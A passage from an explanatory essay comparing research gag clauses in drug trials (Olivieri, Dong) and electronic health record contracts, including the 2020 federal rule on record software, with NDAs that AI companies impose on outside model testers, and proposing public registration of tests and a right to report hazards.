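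CAUT had intervened on Olivieri's behalf before the committee reported, which is a reason for some caution about the committee's findings. But the committee examined hundreds of documents, including important ones that the earlier reviews hadn't considered. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) reviewed later decisions in the case and recorded Olivieri's exoneration.

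None of these inquiries settled how safe and effective deferiprone was. Apotex's expert panel had urged the company to restart the trials to find out which patients benefited, but Apotex refused. European regulators granted the drug a restricted licence in 1999, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for patients whom existing treatments didn't help enough. Even a drug that deserves approval for some patients can have risks that trial participants ought to know about.

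### What changed in medical research

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals announced that they would no longer allow confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks to patients. The new policy would have ruled out the clause in Olivieri's first contract, which the old policy had permitted. But a ban is not enough unless someone also reads the contracts. The University of California already had a ban when Dong signed her contract.

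Clauses like Dong's were fairly common. Rennie cited a study of American university-industry research centres in which 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication and 53% let it delay publication. The American Thyroid Association voted to ask drug companies to drop such restrictions. At the same meeting it narrowly decided against asking Knoll, which provided more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship, to let Dong publish.

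Medical journal editors discussed Dong's case when they met in June 1996. In 2001 a group of leading journals announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsors could withhold the results. From 2005 they also required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. Refusing to publish gives a company a reason to drop a restrictive clause if it wants the prestige of publication, but not if it would rather keep the results secret.

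Registration helps more with that problem, because outsiders can see that a trial took place and ask what happened to the results. But it doesn't release a researcher from a contract. US law has also required companies to post the results of many trials since the late 2000s, though many companies have posted them late or not at all.

AI developers could register outside tests in a similar way. Each entry might give the model, the tester and the date, and become public when the model goes on sale. The entries would contain no hazardous biological information, and readers could use them to see whether the developer had left a test out of its system card.

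### Hospital software that nobody could show

Doctors use electronic health records to read test results and order drugs, so a confusing screen can cause errors that injure patients. Some systems have filled in a default dose or time for a medicine without the doctor's knowledge. A screenshot shows a flaw like this much more clearly than a description does, but software companies' contracts often prohibited hospitals from publishing screenshots.

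In 2015, *Politico* examined 11 contracts between health systems and major software companies. Ten had clauses that could prevent hospitals from disclosing large amounts of information, including safety problems. The companies said they rarely invoked the clauses and used them only to protect intellectual property, according to HealthExec's *EHR contracts contain gag clauses for software problems, concerns*.

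Even a rarely enforced clause can discourage people from publishing. Khairat, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, surveyed professionals who work with electronic health records. Of the 126 whose answers they used, 63% said they couldn't publish screenshots and 21% said they could freely. One hospital official told them that a software company's document explaining its limits on screenshots was itself confidential. The survey went to about 3,000 people, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

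Much like the newspaper stories about unnamed chatbots, a study of how eight record systems graphed test results did not identify which system produced which graph. Clinicians had supplied the screenshots on that condition, and the lead author said that they feared for their jobs, according to a column by the law firm Corboy & Demetrio (2016).

This is good evidence that the contracts hindered safety research. It doesn't show how many injuries freer publication would have prevented, which would be very hard to measure.

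### The 2020 federal rule

In 2015, a US senator asked a panel of experts whether there was any reason for such clauses. All of them, including a software developer, said the clauses should be prohibited, according to the Federal Register (2019). Congress restricted the clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a rule to carry out the act took effect in 2020.

The rule, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, applies to developers whose record systems have federal certification. They may not restrict communication about a product's usability or security, or about users' experiences with it. Hazard reports made to government agencies, hospital accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations have the strongest protection, and developers can't block them even if they contain confidential information. Developers can still impose some restrictions on other communications, such as interviews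 or journal articles.

| What a developer may still restrict | Limits on the restriction |
|---|---|
| What its own employees and contractors disclose | A hospital that develops its own system can't silence staff who use it |
| Details that users can't see, such as source code | None beyond the protection for official reports |
| Use of its intellectual property | It must be no broader than necessary and must allow fair use |
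| Screenshots and videos | The developer can forbid alterations and limit the amount shared, but can't ban them |
| What people learn only from testing before release | This exception ends when the product goes on the market |

Until developers had removed the old clauses from their contracts, they also had to tell customers each year that they wouldn't enforce them. A developer that enforces a prohibited clause risks losing its certification, according to the *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) from ONC, the federal office that runs the programme. This is a serious penalty because more than 94% of American hospitals had adopted certified systems by 2018.

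ONC loosened other parts of the programme in October 2026, cutting 14 certification criteria and revising seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The ban on gag clauses appears to have survived. The contents list of the new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), shows changes to five other sets of conditions for developers.

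There is little sign so far that researchers have published more screenshots since the change. In *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots*, Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) looked at journal articles on the safety and usability of record systems. Screenshots of flaws appeared in 6 of 79 articles (7.6%) from before the change and 3 of 40 (7.5%) from after it. The share of articles that lacked a screenshot but would have benefited from one rose from about 10% to 20%.

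These numbers are small, and some of the later articles may have been written under the old contracts. The study didn't count reports to government agencies or warnings that hospitals shared privately, where the rule may have helped more. Bapna and colleagues suggested that researchers might not understand their new rights, or might fear retaliation from a company that their hospital depends on for repairs. The rule forbids retaliation, but a hospital would have trouble proving that a slow repair was retaliatory.

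A similar rule for chatbots would only partly help Ruth Hale, the hypothetical virologist. She could report a dangerous answer to a health agency, whatever her NDA said. But because she was a paid contractor, the developer could still stop her from telling a newspaper, even after the model went on sale. To help the people who know most about unreleased models, the rule would need a narrower exception for contractors.

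### How different is AI testing?

Olivieri knew whom to warn because her patients were taking the drug, and an ethics board had told her to inform them. A dangerous chatbot answer could harm almost anyone, and no particular person has agreed to the risk or can choose to avoid it. The duty to warn trial patients therefore doesn't directly apply to Hale. The closest equivalent would be a duty to warn an authority that can make the company act.

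Publishing a drug's name, such as Synthroid, or a screenshot of a confusing medication menu would not help an attacker either. The companies in these disputes were protecting sales, reputations and intellectual property. An AI company has those motives too, but it may also have a good security reason to keep a model's name secret for a while. A rule on chatbots would therefore need an exception for hazardous biology, which the health-record rule doesn't have.

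Delaying the release of findings does more damage with AI than with drugs because developers replace chatbots quickly. Dong's results were still useful in 1997 because patients were still taking the same drugs. Independent scientists could also have bought the four thyroid drugs and repeated her study, which they can't do with an unreleased model checkpoint.

Dong's case suggests that outside pressure can help a scientist whose contract seems to leave no options. Knoll let Dong publish after a newspaper investigation and an FDA finding. Both depended on people knowing which company and product were involved, so a tester who can't name either is less likely to get such help.

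### Could a university refuse an AI company's NDA?

A university hired by an AI company to run a test could refuse the terms or rewrite them. The University of California's 1989 guidelines called freedom to publish "fundamental to the university", and its contract manual allowed only research whose results the university could publish. OpenAI's published supplier terms require written approval for every paper and set no deadline, so they would not have met that requirement. The university could have offered the company the 30 days for comments that it offered drug companies. It would have needed a separate arrangement for hazardous details, which the guidelines weren't written to handle.

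But an AI company can also hire a professor privately as a consultant. Many American universities limit how much time professors spend on such work and ask them to disclose conflicts of interest, but leave them to negotiate the contracts themselves. Nothing public shows whether Stanford saw David Relman's agreement before he signed it.

The University of Toronto's publication rules seem to have covered consulting, but in 1995 Olivieri still signed a separate consulting contract with Apotex that had a three-year confidentiality clause. CAUT's committee found that the clause broke university policy, which allowed only one year. The committee thought no clinical researcher should accept such a clause, and it criticised Olivieri for doing so.

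A rule that the university enforces only after a professor has signed a contract can leave the professor worse off. At UCSF, lawyers argued that Dong had signed her contract improperly, and the university then declined to defend her. Rennie thought it should have backed her or asked a court to rule on the clause, since the company knew it was hiring a university researcher with a duty to publish. But a company that hires a professor for private evening work could reply that it never asked for university research. A university that wants to protect its consultants would therefore have to read their NDAs before they sign and promise to defend those who follow its advice.

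Both Rennie and CAUT's committee worried that sponsors would move to more compliant institutions, and both wanted common standards. The committee proposed that research funders require these standards of every institution they support. That requirement would work less well for AI companies, which can hire biologists who don't work at universities.

Universities also have less bargaining power with AI companies than they had with drug companies. Rennie thought that sponsors came to UCSF partly because its reputation would impress regulators and doctors. An AI company can do without that reputation, as OpenAI did when it summarised its ChatGPT Agent panel's views without attributing them to anyone. A university might do better to ask first for something modest, such as the right to report a hazard to a government agency, which makers of hospital software already have to allow.
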